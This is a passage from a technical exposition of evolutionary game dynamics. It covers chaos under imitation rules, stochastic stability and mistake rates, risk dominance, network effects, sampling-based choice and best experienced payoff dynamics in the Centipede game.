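Such a strong response may be unrealistic for imitators. At $s = 8$ and 20% Hawks, 96% of Doves switch at once, but only one in five agents is a Hawk, so most Doves would have to look at several others on the same morning to find one to copy. A simpler rule produces erratic play even when each agent looks at only one other. If every agent copies whomever it meets whenever the other strategy pays more, however small the difference, the share of Hawks goes from 20% to 36%, 59%, 35%, 58%, 33%, 55%, 31%, 52% and 27%. It then stays between 25% and 75% and almost never settles.

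Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, use two-strategy congestion games to compare three discrete-time models that all approach the replicator dynamic as the step size shrinks. A biological model of competition within a species converges at every step size. Pairwise imitation can be stable, unstable or chaotic at large step sizes, depending on where the equilibrium lies. The exponential weights algorithm, which applies the logit formula to accumulated payoffs, almost inevitably becomes chaotic as the step size grows. Knowing that a model approaches the replicator dynamic at small step sizes is therefore not enough to predict what agents do when they switch simultaneously.

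### Which rules produce chaos

In *Diversity in Schumpeterian Games*, Falniowski and Pliś (2025) model innovating and imitating firms with a two-strategy game in which each strategy is better when it is rare. They state that, in continuous time, the population reaches the mixed equilibrium from every mixed start if agents switch only to the better-paid strategy. With two strategies, the state moves along a line, always towards the equilibrium, and can't jump over it.

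Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, prove that for every such game there are a protocol and a step size that make play chaotic and the equilibrium unstable. Agents still switch only to the better-paid strategy, and the protocol can be imitative or based on direct comparison. Chaos here is in Li and Yorke's sense, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting shares from which any two paths come arbitrarily close and move apart again infinitely often.

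The proof uses a theorem about continuous maps $G$ of an interval to itself. If some share $x$ falls in one step but lies above its starting value after three, so that

$$G(x) < x < G(G(G(x))),$$

then the map has a cycle of period 3, which implies cycles of every period and Li-Yorke chaos. The imitation rule with $s = 8$ satisfies this condition, since a Hawk share of 60% becomes 22%, then 99% and then 87%.

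The theorem states only that some suitable protocol exists, and the direct-comparison protocols in the proof are artificial. In one example, 20% of agents use strategy A at equilibrium. When 25% use it, every A user switches away, but when 40% use it, only a quarter of them switch, although the gain from switching is four times as large. Bielawski and colleagues leave open whether the Smith, BNN or best response rules can be chaotic, and suspect that chaos under these rules would require more complex games.

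For imitation the result is much stronger when the equilibrium is an even split. Let $r_{AB}(x)$ be the rate at which an A user copies a B user it has met when a share $x$ of the population uses A, and $r_{BA}(x)$ the rate in the other direction. If

$$r_{AB}(x) + r_{AB}(1-x) = r_{BA}(x) + r_{BA}(1-x)$$

for every $x$, play is chaotic once the step is large enough. The condition says that agents treat the two strategies alike, taking each state together with its mirror image. Pairwise imitation in Hawk-Dove satisfies it.

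When the equilibrium is not an even split, Bielawski and colleagues obtain chaos from pairwise imitation by letting agents respond more strongly to a gain from switching in one direction than to an equal gain from switching in the other. In their construction, if 40% use A at equilibrium, B users respond 2.25 times as strongly as A users.

Chaos in this sense can occur even when nearly every path converges, because the chaotic set can be very small. For an equilibrium at 25%, with the strongest response the model allows, there is a narrow range of step sizes at which some starting shares lead to the equilibrium and others to lasting erratic motion. If the equilibrium lies between one third and two thirds, a large enough step also makes it unstable, so paths no longer typically converge to it. Outside that range, Bielawski and colleagues get the same result by capping the response to large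 payoff differences.

Large steps require something that makes agents act together. Bielawski and colleagues mention companies that all change their policies at the same time of year, after annual reports. Commuters who reconsider for independent reasons are much closer to the continuous model.

### What simulations of finite populations show

An agent-based simulation follows individual agents instead of shares, so it can test how well the mean dynamic approximates their behavior. For the approximation to hold, *Mean Dynamics* requires many agents, a limited time span and a low probability of revising at each tick of the simulation. A large population does not make up for a high revision probability, because if every agent revises at every tick, even an infinite population follows the step-by-step map and may alternate or become chaotic where the mean dynamic converges.

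The textbook's simulations use the Coordination game and start with 30% of agents on strategy 2, the better convention. Agents revise with probability 0.05 per tick, so 20 ticks equal one unit of time. In the example that varies the population size, the predicted equation for the share $x$ using strategy 2 is $\dot x = x(1-x)/6$, under which the share takes about 365 ticks to rise from 30% to 90%. Runs with 10 agents stray far from this curve, since each switch moves the share by ten percentage points. Runs with 100 and 1,000 agents follow it more closely, and runs with 10,000 follow it most closely. Park and colleagues prove that the differential-equation approximation also holds, over any fixed time span, when payoffs have memory.

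The same chapter then keeps 1,000 agents and the 30% start but varies two details: how revising agents choose, and whether they judge a strategy by its expected payoff or by the result of one encounter. At the start, strategy 1 has the higher expected payoff, 0.7 against 0.6. The mean dynamics predict that the population ends up on these strategies:

| Decision rule | One encounter | Expected payoff |
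|---|---|---|
| Copy another agent if it did better | 1 | 1 |
| Copy with probability proportional to the difference | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the best of all strategies | 2 | 1 |
| Compare with a random strategy, switch in proportion to the difference | 2 | 1 |
| Choose with probability proportional to payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Choose with probability proportional to payoff to the tenth power | 2 | 1 |

The simulations agree with these predictions. Coordination is a potential game, and each of the first four rules has positive correlation when agents use expected payoffs. The general theorem therefore predicts that these rules all lead to strategy 1 from this start, and the textbook's table shows that they do. This is more encouraging than the textbook's conclusion that details matter and that its results make a simple general theory unlikely.

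The rule that chooses in proportion to payoff lacks positive correlation. At the start it picks strategy 2 with probability 0.6/1.3, or 46%, although strategy 2 has the lower payoff. Only 30% of agents were using strategy 2, so its share grows. Choosing in proportion to the tenth power of payoff is close to best response and leads to strategy 1 again. The other reversals come from agents who judge each strategy by a single encounter. Their results depend on whom they happened to meet, and the theorem about expected payoffs does not cover this case.

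## Rare mistakes and the choice between equilibria in the long run

Under the mean dynamic, a population that starts Coordination with 70% of its agents on strategy 1 settles at the worse of the two uniform equilibria and stays there. A finite population can leave that equilibrium if agents sometimes make mistakes, because occasionally enough of them will err at once to make strategy 2 the better choice. Foster and Young introduced this idea in 1990. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in a separate paper, used it to predict which of several equilibria a population will play in the long run.

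### Counting mistakes

Suppose ten agents play Coordination and all reconsider their strategies in every period. Each agent chooses the strategy that paid more in the previous period, but with probability 0.05 it errs and uses the other one. Errors are independent across agents, and a strategy's payoff is its average against all ten agents. If $k$ agents use strategy 2, strategy 1 pays $(10-k)/10$ and strategy 2 pays $2k/10$, so strategy 2 pays more when $k$ is at least 4.

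When everyone uses strategy 1, a mistake or two has no lasting effect, because the agents who erred go back in the next period. The population leaves only if at least four agents err at once, which happens with probability

$$p_1 = \sum_{k=4}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.00103,$$

or once in about 1,000 periods on average. To leave strategy 2, the population needs at least seven simultaneous mistakes. The probability $p_2$ of that is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so the average wait is about 12 million periods. Over a very long time the population therefore spends only about one period in 12,500 at or near strategy 1.

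The prediction becomes sharper as mistakes become rarer. For a small mistake rate $\varepsilon$, $p_1$ is about $210\,\varepsilon^4$ and $p_2$ about $120\,\varepsilon^7$, so the time spent at strategy 2 is about $1.75/\varepsilon^3$ times the time spent at strategy 1. At a mistake rate of 1% this ratio is about 1.75 million, and it grows without limit as the rate goes to zero. A state is *stochastically stable* if its long-run share of time stays above zero in this limit. Here the only such state is the one where everyone uses strategy 2. This result depends only on the exponent 4 being smaller than 7, not on the binomial coefficients 210 and 120.

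Young's model instead has a separate population for each role in the game. In every round, one agent from each population looks at a random sample of recent rounds and plays a best response to it. The method is the same, and so is the prediction for games with two strategies.

With more than two equilibria, we have to compare chains of transitions. Suppose we add to Coordination a third strategy that gives a payoff of 3 when two of its users meet. The population moves to strategy 3 from strategy 1 if 25% of agents choose strategy 3 by mistake, and from strategy 2 if 40% do, for a total of 65%. The smallest total for reaching strategy 2 from both other equilibria is 85%, with 25% needed to move from strategy 1 to strategy 3 and 60% to move from strategy 3 to strategy 2. The smallest total for strategy 1 is 115%. Young's rule selects the equilibrium with the smallest total, which is strategy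 3.

### Risk dominance

In a symmetric game with two strategies, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the one whose strategy has the higher payoff when half the population uses each. Harsanyi and Selten called such an equilibrium *risk dominant*, because its strategy is the safer choice for a player who does not know what the other will do. In Coordination, strategy 2 has a payoff of 1 against an even split and strategy 1 has a payoff of 0.5. A strategy that is better at an even split becomes the better choice before half the population uses it, so its equilibrium takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave.

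In Coordination, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the higher payoff, but this is not true of every game. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a game in which two users of strategy 1 get 8 each and two users of strategy 2 get 6 each. When the strategies differ, the user of strategy 1 gets 0 and the user of strategy 2 gets 4. Against an even split, strategy 1 yields 4 and strategy 2 yields 5, so strategy 2 is risk dominant, although everyone would get more if all used strategy 1. With ten agents, it again takes four mistakes to leave strategy 1 and seven to leave strategy 2. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at the worse equilibrium.

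### Any equilibrium, with suitable mistakes

Bergin and Lipman object to the constant rate of mistakes. If mistakes stand for experiments, they ask, why would agents experiment as much when everyone earns 8, the highest payoff in the game, as when everyone earns 6? Suppose that agents err with probability $\varepsilon$ when strategy 2 is the better choice but only with probability $\varepsilon^a$ when strategy 1 is better. The population then leaves strategy 1 with a probability of order $\varepsilon^{4a}$ and strategy 2 with a probability of order $\varepsilon^7$. If $a$ is greater than 7/4, the population spends nearly all its time at strategy 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In large populations the threshold for $a$ is 3/2.

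Their theorem is much more general. It covers any adjustment process with finitely many states, any long-run distribution the process could have without mistakes, and any reasonable account of how mistakes move the population. In each case there are mistake rates, as small as we like, that bring the long-run distribution as close as we like to the chosen one. In a coordination game, the long-run outcome can therefore be either equilibrium, or any division of time between the two. Mistakes select a particular equilibrium only because the modeller has restricted how their rates vary from state to state.

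The key restriction is that all mistake rates go to zero at the same speed. If agents err at strategy 1 at a constant fraction of the rate at strategy 2, however small the fraction, strategy 2 remains stochastically stable. But a population has only one set of mistake rates, so we can't learn by observing it how fast each rate would go to zero. In the ten-agent game, suppose the rate is 5% at strategy 2 and 0.25% at strategy 1. Leaving strategy 1 then takes about 120 million periods and leaving strategy 2 about 12 million, so the population spends over 90% of its time at strategy 1. Strategy 2 is stochastically stable if we treat 0.25% as one twentieth of 5%, but strategy 1 is if we treat it as 5% squared. If the ratio stays at one twentieth, the population spends most of its time at strategy 2 only when the higher rate falls below about 2%.

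In *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, Azomahou and Opolot (2014) avoid the ambiguity by asking which outcome is most likely in the long run under a given model of mistakes. With the rates above, that outcome is strategy 1.

Experience may also lower mistake rates. Bergin and Lipman report a result by Blume in which the mistake rate at a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it. The states that the population happens to visit early then become hard to leave, and again many long-run outcomes are possible.

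### Slips and intentions

Bergin and Lipman wanted a theory of why agents make mistakes. van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, offer one in which avoiding mistakes takes effort. An agent chooses its own mistake probability $\varepsilon$ and pays a cost $\delta\, v(\varepsilon)$, which rises steeply as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. With $v(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon - \ln \varepsilon$, an agent who would lose $l$ by erring chooses

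$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta}{\delta + l}.$$

Agents are more careful where mistakes would lower their payoffs more. In Bergin and Lipman's game, using the wrong strategy lowers an agent's payoff by 4 when everyone else uses strategy 1 and by 6 when everyone else uses strategy 2. As the disutility of effort shrinks to zero ($\delta \to 0$), mistakes at strategy 1 are about 1.5 times as common as at strategy 2. Because this ratio stays fixed, strategy 2 remains stochastically stable.

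This holds for every symmetric game with two strategies and two strict equilibria, since a mistake always loses an agent more payoff at the risk-dominant one. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore harder to leave, because more agents have to err and each is less likely to. These agents err less where a mistake loses them more, unlike Bergin and Lipman's agents, who experiment less where payoffs are high. The equilibrium with the higher payoff need not be the one where a mistake loses more.

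When the two players have different roles, van Damme and Weibull need further conditions to show that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in the long run. Suppose two strategies give the players 5 and 1 if both use the first, 2 each if both use the second, and nothing otherwise. The first equilibrium is risk dominant, but the second player loses only 1 by a mistake there, while every other mistake loses at least 2. Under some assumptions about the effort needed to avoid mistakes, those that lose 1 are vastly more common than those that lose 2, and the populations can then spend most of their time at the second equilibrium. The two populations must also find it about equally hard to avoid mistakes. If only one of them makes mistakes, the long-run outcome is the equilibrium that the other prefers, at least in the example they give.

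Sandholm describes a related approach, in which agents revise one at a time and respond to noisy payoffs. Errors are then most likely near the boundary between the two basins, where the strategies have almost the same payoff. To find how hard an equilibrium is to leave, we add up the payoff disadvantage at each step on the way out. In Coordination with logit agents, the sum is $N/6$ on the way out of strategy 1 and $2N/3$ on the way out of strategy 2. Each sum is $N$ times the difference in potential between the equilibrium and the boundary. The second sum is four times the first, whereas counting only the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium gives a ratio of two to one.

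Agents may also deviate intentionally. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, list three standard models: deviations at a constant rate, deviations that depend on payoffs, and the *directed* deviations of Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, which agents make on purpose and only in certain directions. For example, when two groups prefer different conventions, only the group that dislikes the current one has a reason to deviate from it.

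The equilibrium a population settles on can depend on why agents deviate. If the agents in Bergin and Lipman's game deviate only in the hope of reaching a better equilibrium, they never deviate when everyone uses strategy 1. The population eventually leaves strategy 2 and then stays at strategy 1. If the same agents deviated by accident, they would end up at strategy 2. Theory can't determine which kind of deviation people make, so Lim and Neary designed an experiment to find out. More than 92% of their subjects' choices were best responses, so the models differ only in how they account for the rest.

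### How long the long run is

Even if we knew the mistake rates, a population might take too long to reach its stochastically stable state for the prediction to matter. The table shows the average number of periods before a population leaves each equilibrium of Coordination when agents err with probability 0.05.

| Agents | Mistakes to leave strategy 1 | Average wait | Mistakes to leave strategy 2 | Average wait |
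|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 7 | 12 million |
| 20 | 7 | 29,000 | 14 | 56 trillion |
| 50 | 17 | 6.5 billion | 34 | $8 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 100 | 34 | $8 \times 10^{18}$ | 67 | $3 \times 10^{61}$ |

If 100 agents each reconsidered once a second, they would need about 250 billion years on average to leave strategy 1, although everyone playing strategy 2 is the only stochastically stable state. Rarer mistakes increase the share of time the population spends at strategy 2 in the long run, but they also lengthen the wait. With ten agents, lowering the mistake rate to 1% increases the time to leave strategy 1 from about 1,000 periods to about 500,000.

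Sandholm adds that the population may never leave an equilibrium if mistake rates fall over time or the population keeps growing. Suppose one new agent joins the ten at strategy 1 in every period and also starts with strategy 1. The chance of enough simultaneous mistakes to leave the equilibrium shrinks so quickly that it adds up to well under 1% over all periods. He concludes that, except over very long horizons, modellers may do better with predictions that depend on where play began. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, likewise finds that historical factors largely determine play in large populations where all agents are equally likely to meet.

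Large noise can greatly shorten the wait. Under logit with noise 0.5, Coordination has a single rest point, so the population has no barrier to cross. Starting with everyone on strategy 1, the mean dynamic reaches 90% on strategy 2 after about 6 units of time, or six revisions per agent, whatever the population size. With noise 0.2, there are three rest points, and large populations wait a very long time.

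### Neighbours

Ellison addresses the problem of long waits by noting that people mostly interact with a few neighbours. Agents sit on a circle, and each plays Coordination with the two next to it, using the same strategy against both. An agent whose neighbours use different strategies gets 1 in total from strategy 1 and 2 from strategy 2, so one neighbour playing strategy 2 is enough to make it choose strategy 2.

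Suppose that all 100 agents use strategy 1 and two adjacent agents err in the same period. Each now has a neighbour on strategy 2, so both keep it, and the agents on either side of them adopt it too. The block grows by two agents per period and covers the circle after 49 periods. With a mistake rate of 0.05, such a pair appears about once every five periods, and other pairs start blocks of their own in the meantime. The population therefore changes to strategy 2 within about 50 periods, compared with the $8 \times 10^{18}$ it needs when everyone plays everyone. A larger circle hardly takes longer, because more pairs appear on it. (If agents reconsider at different times, a single mistake can be enough.)

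Returning to strategy 1 is even harder than before, because an agent switches back only if both its neighbours use strategy 1. As long as two adjacent agents still use strategy 2, strategy 2 spreads again. Local interaction thus speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium without changing which equilibrium is selected in the long run.

Strategies spread less easily on some networks than on a circle. In *Contagion*, Morris (2001) studies when a strategy can spread from a finite group to an entire infinite population through best responses alone. He finds that strategies spread most easily if interaction is sufficiently uniform across the network and the number of agents within $k$ steps of any agent does not grow exponentially with $k$. On a circle this number is $2k$. In a network where each person's friends have many other friends, it grows exponentially, so agents at the edge of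 the group have most of their contacts outside it.

According to Lim and Neary, later work by Montanari and Saberi, by Kreindler and Young, and by Azomahou and Opolot shows that convergence is typically much faster on networks than under uniform matching.

Ellison (2000) shows that evolution is also faster when it passes through a series of intermediate steady states. Suppose that a transition among ten agents takes eight mistakes, and that each agent makes a mistake with probability 0.05 per period. If all eight mistakes have to happen in the same period, the average wait is over 600 million periods. If the population can settle after four mistakes and then needs four more, the average wait is about 2,000 periods.

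### Which limit comes first

The mean dynamic predicts that a population at strategy 1 stays there, and stochastic stability predicts that it ends up at strategy 2. Both are correct, because they take limits in a different order. Write $P(N,T)$ for the probability that $N$ agents who start at strategy 1 and err with probability 0.05 have left it by period $T$. Then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P(N,T) = 0 \ \text{ for every } T, \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty} P(N,T) = 1 \ \text{ for every } N.$$

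The first limit is the one in Kurtz's theorem. The second holds the population fixed and lets time go to infinity. For a horizon of 1,000 periods, $P$ is 64% with 10 agents, 3% with 20 and less than one in a million with 50. So 1,000 periods is already a fairly long run for 10 agents but a very short one for 50, and with 50 agents the equilibrium nearest to where they started is by far the better forecast.

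The mistake rate gives a third limit. In the usual definition of stochastic stability, time goes to infinity first and then the mistake rate goes to zero, with the population held fixed. Sandholm reports that Binmore and Samuelson object to this because, where evolutionary models are appropriate, the noise in people's decisions is not negligible and populations are large. They would keep the noise fixed and take time to infinity first, then population size. In Coordination with a 5% mistake rate, this also selects strategy 2, except that at any time about 5% of agents use strategy 1 by mistake. The waiting time in this game still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

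## Agents who judge strategies from a few trials

Most of the protocols so far assume that a revising agent knows each strategy's current payoff. Real agents often have to estimate payoffs from a few observations. A driver who knows how traffic slows each road may ask two colleagues which way they drove and work out the better road from their answers. A newcomer who knows nothing about the roads may try each one once and keep using the faster one. Both procedures respond to payoffs, but under either one a population can move away from a Nash equilibrium that fully informed agents who best respond would never leave.

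### Asking two other agents

In Coordination, strategy 2 is the better choice once more than a third of the population uses it. Suppose that a revising agent looks at what two randomly chosen agents are using and plays a best response to that sample. If one of the two uses strategy 2, the sample suggests a share of one half, so the agent picks strategy 2. It picks strategy 1 only if both use strategy 1, which has probability $(1-x)^2$ when a share $x$ of the population uses strategy 2. The share therefore follows

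$$\dot x = 1 - (1-x)^2 - x = x - x^2.$$

This is positive whenever $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so strategy 2 spreads to the whole population from any positive starting share. Its share rises from 1% to 90% in 6.8 units of time, or about seven revisions per agent. Under exact best response, a population that starts with less than one third of agents playing strategy 2 goes to strategy 1 instead.

Sampling agents estimate the share using strategy 2 correctly on average, but the effects of their errors on their choices don't cancel out. When 10% of agents use strategy 2, an agent who sees none of them picks strategy 1, as a fully informed agent would. An agent who sees at least one overestimates the share and picks strategy 2. In total, 19% of revising agents choose strategy 2, so its share grows even though it pays 0.2 and strategy 1 pays 0.9. The dynamic lacks positive correlation, so the usual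 proof that strict equilibria are stable does not apply.

In the previous section, 100 agents playing strategy 1 needed 34 simultaneous mistakes to leave it. If they sample two others, one mistake is enough about half the time, because strategy 2 at first gains two users for every one it loses.

An agent who samples four others and sees only one using strategy 2 estimates its share at a quarter, which is too low for the agent to choose it. The agent needs to see at least two, so strategy 2 takes over only if more than about 23% of the population uses it at the start.

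### p-dominance

A strategy is *p-dominant* if it is the only best response whenever at least a share $p$ of the population uses it. The smaller $p$ is, the more demanding the condition. In Coordination, strategy 2 is p-dominant for every $p$ above one third. *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015) studies agents who take samples of size $k \ge 2$ in games where some strategy is $1/k$-dominant. An agent then chooses that strategy if at least one person in the sample uses it, so its share $x$ grows at a rate of at least $(1-x) - (1-x)^k$. This rate is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so the strategy takes over from any starting state in which somebody uses it.

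Not everyone has to be so poorly informed. If a fraction $\lambda_\ell$ of revising agents draw samples of size $\ell$, the result still holds when

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \lambda_\ell\left[1 - \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^{\ell}\right] > \frac1k.$$

The left side is the probability that a revising agent has a sample of at most $k$ and sees at least one agent using the strategy, when a share $1/k$ of the population uses it. For $k=4$, it is enough if 37% of agents sample exactly four others, and for $k=10$, if 15% sample exactly ten, even if everyone else knows the population state perfectly. For $k=2$, two thirds is enough. In Coordination, slightly more than 60% is enough, because the well-informed agents also switch to strategy 2 once its share passes one third.

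Oyama and colleagues extend the result to games where a strategy becomes $1/k$-dominant only after others have died out. In a game due to Young, the payoffs are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 7 & 5 \\ 0 & 5 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Agents who sample two others pick strategy 1 only if both use it, so strategy 1 disappears. An agent who samples one user of strategy 2 and one of strategy 3 picks strategy 3, so strategy 3 takes over. Models that select an equilibrium through rare mistakes predict strategy 2 in this game, but their prediction takes much longer to become relevant because it depends on rare events.

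Agents who only sample never leave a strict equilibrium at which everyone uses the same strategy, because every sample then contains only that strategy. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, lets agents choose by logit after they sample, so the population can leave such an equilibrium. With samples of two, any game with two strategies has a single rest point, and every path converges to it. In Coordination at a noise level of 0.2, fully informed logit agents can get stuck near strategy 1, but those who sample two others always end up with more than 99.9% on strategy 2. If they all start on strategy 1, 90% are on strategy 2 after about eight units of time.

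### Trying each strategy

An agent who samples others' choices must still know the payoff table. In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) instead assume that players know only their own list of strategies. A player tries each strategy once, or $k$ times, against randomly drawn opponents and adopts the one that did best. The population equations for agents who revise this way are called *best experienced payoff dynamics*.

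In one of their examples, strategy $a$ pays 2 against $a$ and 4 against $b$, while $b$ pays 3 against $a$ and 1 against $b$. Suppose a share $x$ uses $a$. If the agent's trial of $a$ meets a user of $b$, it pays 4, which no trial of $b$ can match. If it meets a user of $a$, strategy $a$ still wins when the trial of $b$ meets a user of $b$. The share therefore follows

$$\dot x = (1-x) + x(1-x) - x = 1 - x - x^2,$$

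which is zero at $x \approx 0.62$. The mixed Nash equilibrium is at 0.75. At the rest point $a$ pays 2.76 on average and $b$ only 2.24, but 38% of agents use $b$ because it did better in their own two trials. With one trial per strategy, only the order of the payoffs matters. If $a$ paid 400 against $b$ instead of 4, the Nash share would rise to 99.75%, and the rest point would stay at 62%.

A reviser tests each strategy against a different opponent, so even a strictly dominated strategy can do best in the tests. Suppose two people each own two books, value their own at 1 each and the other's at 3 each, and decide separately how many to give away. Giving none always pays more than giving any, and when everyone gives none, each gets 2. If a small share $\varepsilon$ of people starts to give, a reviser has probability $\varepsilon$ of meeting a giver when testing "give one" and the same probability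 when testing "give two". In either case that test pays at least 3, while the other tests probably pay 2 or less. Giving therefore gains about two new users for each one it loses. Osborne and Rubinstein find a rest point at which 52% give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both.

More trials can increase the use of a dominated strategy. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) studies a game in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets $1+g$ while the cooperator gets $-l$. If agents try each strategy once, cooperation does better only when they meet a cooperator while testing cooperation and a defector while testing defection. When a share $x$ cooperates, this has probability $x(1-x)$, which is less than $x$, so cooperation dies out.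 When cooperation is rare, agents who try each strategy twice are about twice as likely to meet a cooperator while testing cooperation. If $l$ is below 1, one such meeting outweighs the loss in the other trial, so cooperation spreads. If $g$ is also below 1, about 28% of agents cooperate at the stable rest point.

Arigapudi and colleagues compare this with 29 laboratory sessions, in which 37% of choices were cooperative on average. They consider two or three trials most plausible for laboratory subjects. For these they predict 24% to 33% cooperation when $l$ is below a threshold (1 for two trials, 1/2 for three) and none when it is above. The observed average is higher than any of these predictions, but their model does better on the pattern across games. Cooperation fell as $l$ rose and did not depend on $g$, whereas quantal response equilibrium predicts that it falls with both.

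Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019) prove in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* that, with enough trials, a strictly dominant strategy takes over from every start. With few trials, the outcome also depends on how many strategies agents test. If they test only two of three, a strategy that always yields 1 can survive alongside one that always yields 2, because some agents compare the first only with a third strategy that sometimes yields 0.

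### The Centipede game

In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Continuing lowers the chooser's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Both get 0 if the first player stops at once, and both get 4 if nobody stops in a game with four turns. But the player with the last turn gains 1 by stopping there, so the other would do better to stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each turn back to the first. In every Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once.

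*Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) assumes a large population for each of the two roles. A revising agent plays each of its strategies once, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the highest payoff. Ties go to the strategy that stops earliest, the rule least favourable to cooperation.

If everyone stops at the first opportunity, the population is at rest. With only two turns, it returns to this state from every start, but with three or more it moves away after any disturbance. Suppose there are four turns, and in each role a small share $\varepsilon$ of agents stops at the second turn and another share $\varepsilon$ never stops. A second mover who tests never stopping has probability $2\varepsilon$ of meeting a first mover who continues. In the second mover's other tests, the first mover almost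 certainly stops at once and the second mover gets 0. If the first mover continues in the test of never stopping, that strategy therefore almost certainly does best. So about $2\varepsilon$ of revising second movers choose it, while only $\varepsilon$ were using it. As more agents continue, continuing earns a higher payoff on average, and the share who continue keeps growing.

The population settles at a state where most agents continue until near the end. With six turns, three for each player, the shares are:

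| | Stops at first turn | Stops at second turn | Stops at third turn | Never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First movers | 3 in a billion | 11.3% | 50.2% | 38.5% |
| Second movers | 0.1% | 33.6% | 42.0% | 24.3% |

The length of the game hardly affects the shares that stop at each of the last turns. In the four-turn game, they differ from the shares given above by less than 0.2 percentage points. First movers in that game earn 0.9 on average and second movers earn 2.7, whereas both earn nothing at the Nash equilibria. About a quarter of second movers never stop, although stopping at the last turn never pays less and sometimes pays more.

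For games of three to six turns, Sandholm and colleagues solved the equations exactly and proved that the cooperative state is stable and that the only other rest point is the one where everyone stops at once. For three turns, they also proved that the distance to the cooperative state always shrinks. For four to 20 turns, they checked this numerically at a billion random states for each length and found no exception, so convergence from almost every start is very likely but not proved for these lengths. The result also holds when agents test fewer strategies. Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán (2022) study agents who test only two in *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation in the Centipede game*.

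### What more trials do

Cooperation can persist even when agents test each strategy many times, whereas under exact best response every path leads to the set of Nash equilibria. The state where everyone stops immediately is unstable as long as there are fewer trials than turns. With more trials it becomes locally stable, but in the four-turn game, with up to 100 trials, fewer than 0.01% of possible starting states lead to it. A change of behaviour by 0.2% of first movers is enough to move the population away from it.

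In the four-turn game, the share of first movers who continue at their first turn falls slowly:

| Trials of each strategy | First movers who continue at first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 32 | 79% |
| 50 | cycles between 50% and 83% |
| 100 | cycles between 28% and 70% |
| 200 | cycles between 16% and 45% |

With 32 trials, 6.6% of second movers still never stop. Never stopping gives them an average payoff of 2.00, and stopping at their last turn gives 2.21. The difference between the two averages over 32 trials has a standard deviation of 0.37, so never stopping looks better in about 28% of tests. More trials reduce this noise, but they also make more first movers stop at once. Every second-mover strategy gets 0 against those agents, so the strategies' payoffs move closer together. The two effects nearly cancel, and the share of second movers who never stop stays between 6.5% and 7% from 15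 to about 50 trials.

An agent who tries each of three strategies 200 times would have to play 600 matches for a single revision, and the model assumes that no one else changes strategy during those matches. Calculations with few trials are therefore more realistic.

### A failure or another equilibrium

These populations do not reach a Nash equilibrium. In the four-turn game, first movers who stop at once earn 0 and could earn about 1 with either of their other strategies. Osborne and Rubinstein treat the rest point as a separate solution concept, the *S(k) equilibrium*, at which the share of agents using each strategy equals the probability that it does best in a test of $k$ trials per strategy. Their concept is static, and Sethi turned it into a dynamic in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*. Like logit equilibrium, S(k) equilibrium has a free parameter,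 with the number of trials in place of the noise level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing from one trial to two can determine whether anyone cooperates.

Sandholm and colleagues say that such rest points "should not be understood as equilibria in the traditional game-theoretic sense", because agents keep switching strategies while the share using each one stays constant. In the four-turn Centipede game with one trial, about 59% of revising first movers and 65% of revising second movers change strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein instead describe newcomers who test once on arrival and then keep their choice, so nobody ever switches. The shares follow the same equation in both cases, so we can't tell from them which description is right.

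It matters more whether people would really choose this way. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that in Centipede a second mover counts tests in which the first mover stopped at once, although the second mover's strategy made no difference in them. Someone who understood the game would ignore those tests, so Osborne and Rubinstein consider their concept sensible there only if players don't understand the game's structure. Sandholm and colleagues see the same feature as an advantage, because one play of the game usually reveals only part of an opponent's plan and their agents need to remember only their own payoffs. This way of choosing is therefore easier to defend for people who learn a game by playing it than for subjects who have just read its rules.

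The rest point is also a poor prediction when it is unstable. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, as the number of trials grows, any limit of S(k) equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. In the four-turn game with 100 trials, an S(k) equilibrium exists, but the population circles around it, and neither S(k) equilibrium nor Nash equilibrium describes what the agents do.

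## Laboratory games with one mixed equilibrium

Two games can have the same unique equilibrium even though play moves toward it in one game and away from it in the other. An experimenter can therefore change the payoffs without changing the Nash prediction and see whether people behave differently.

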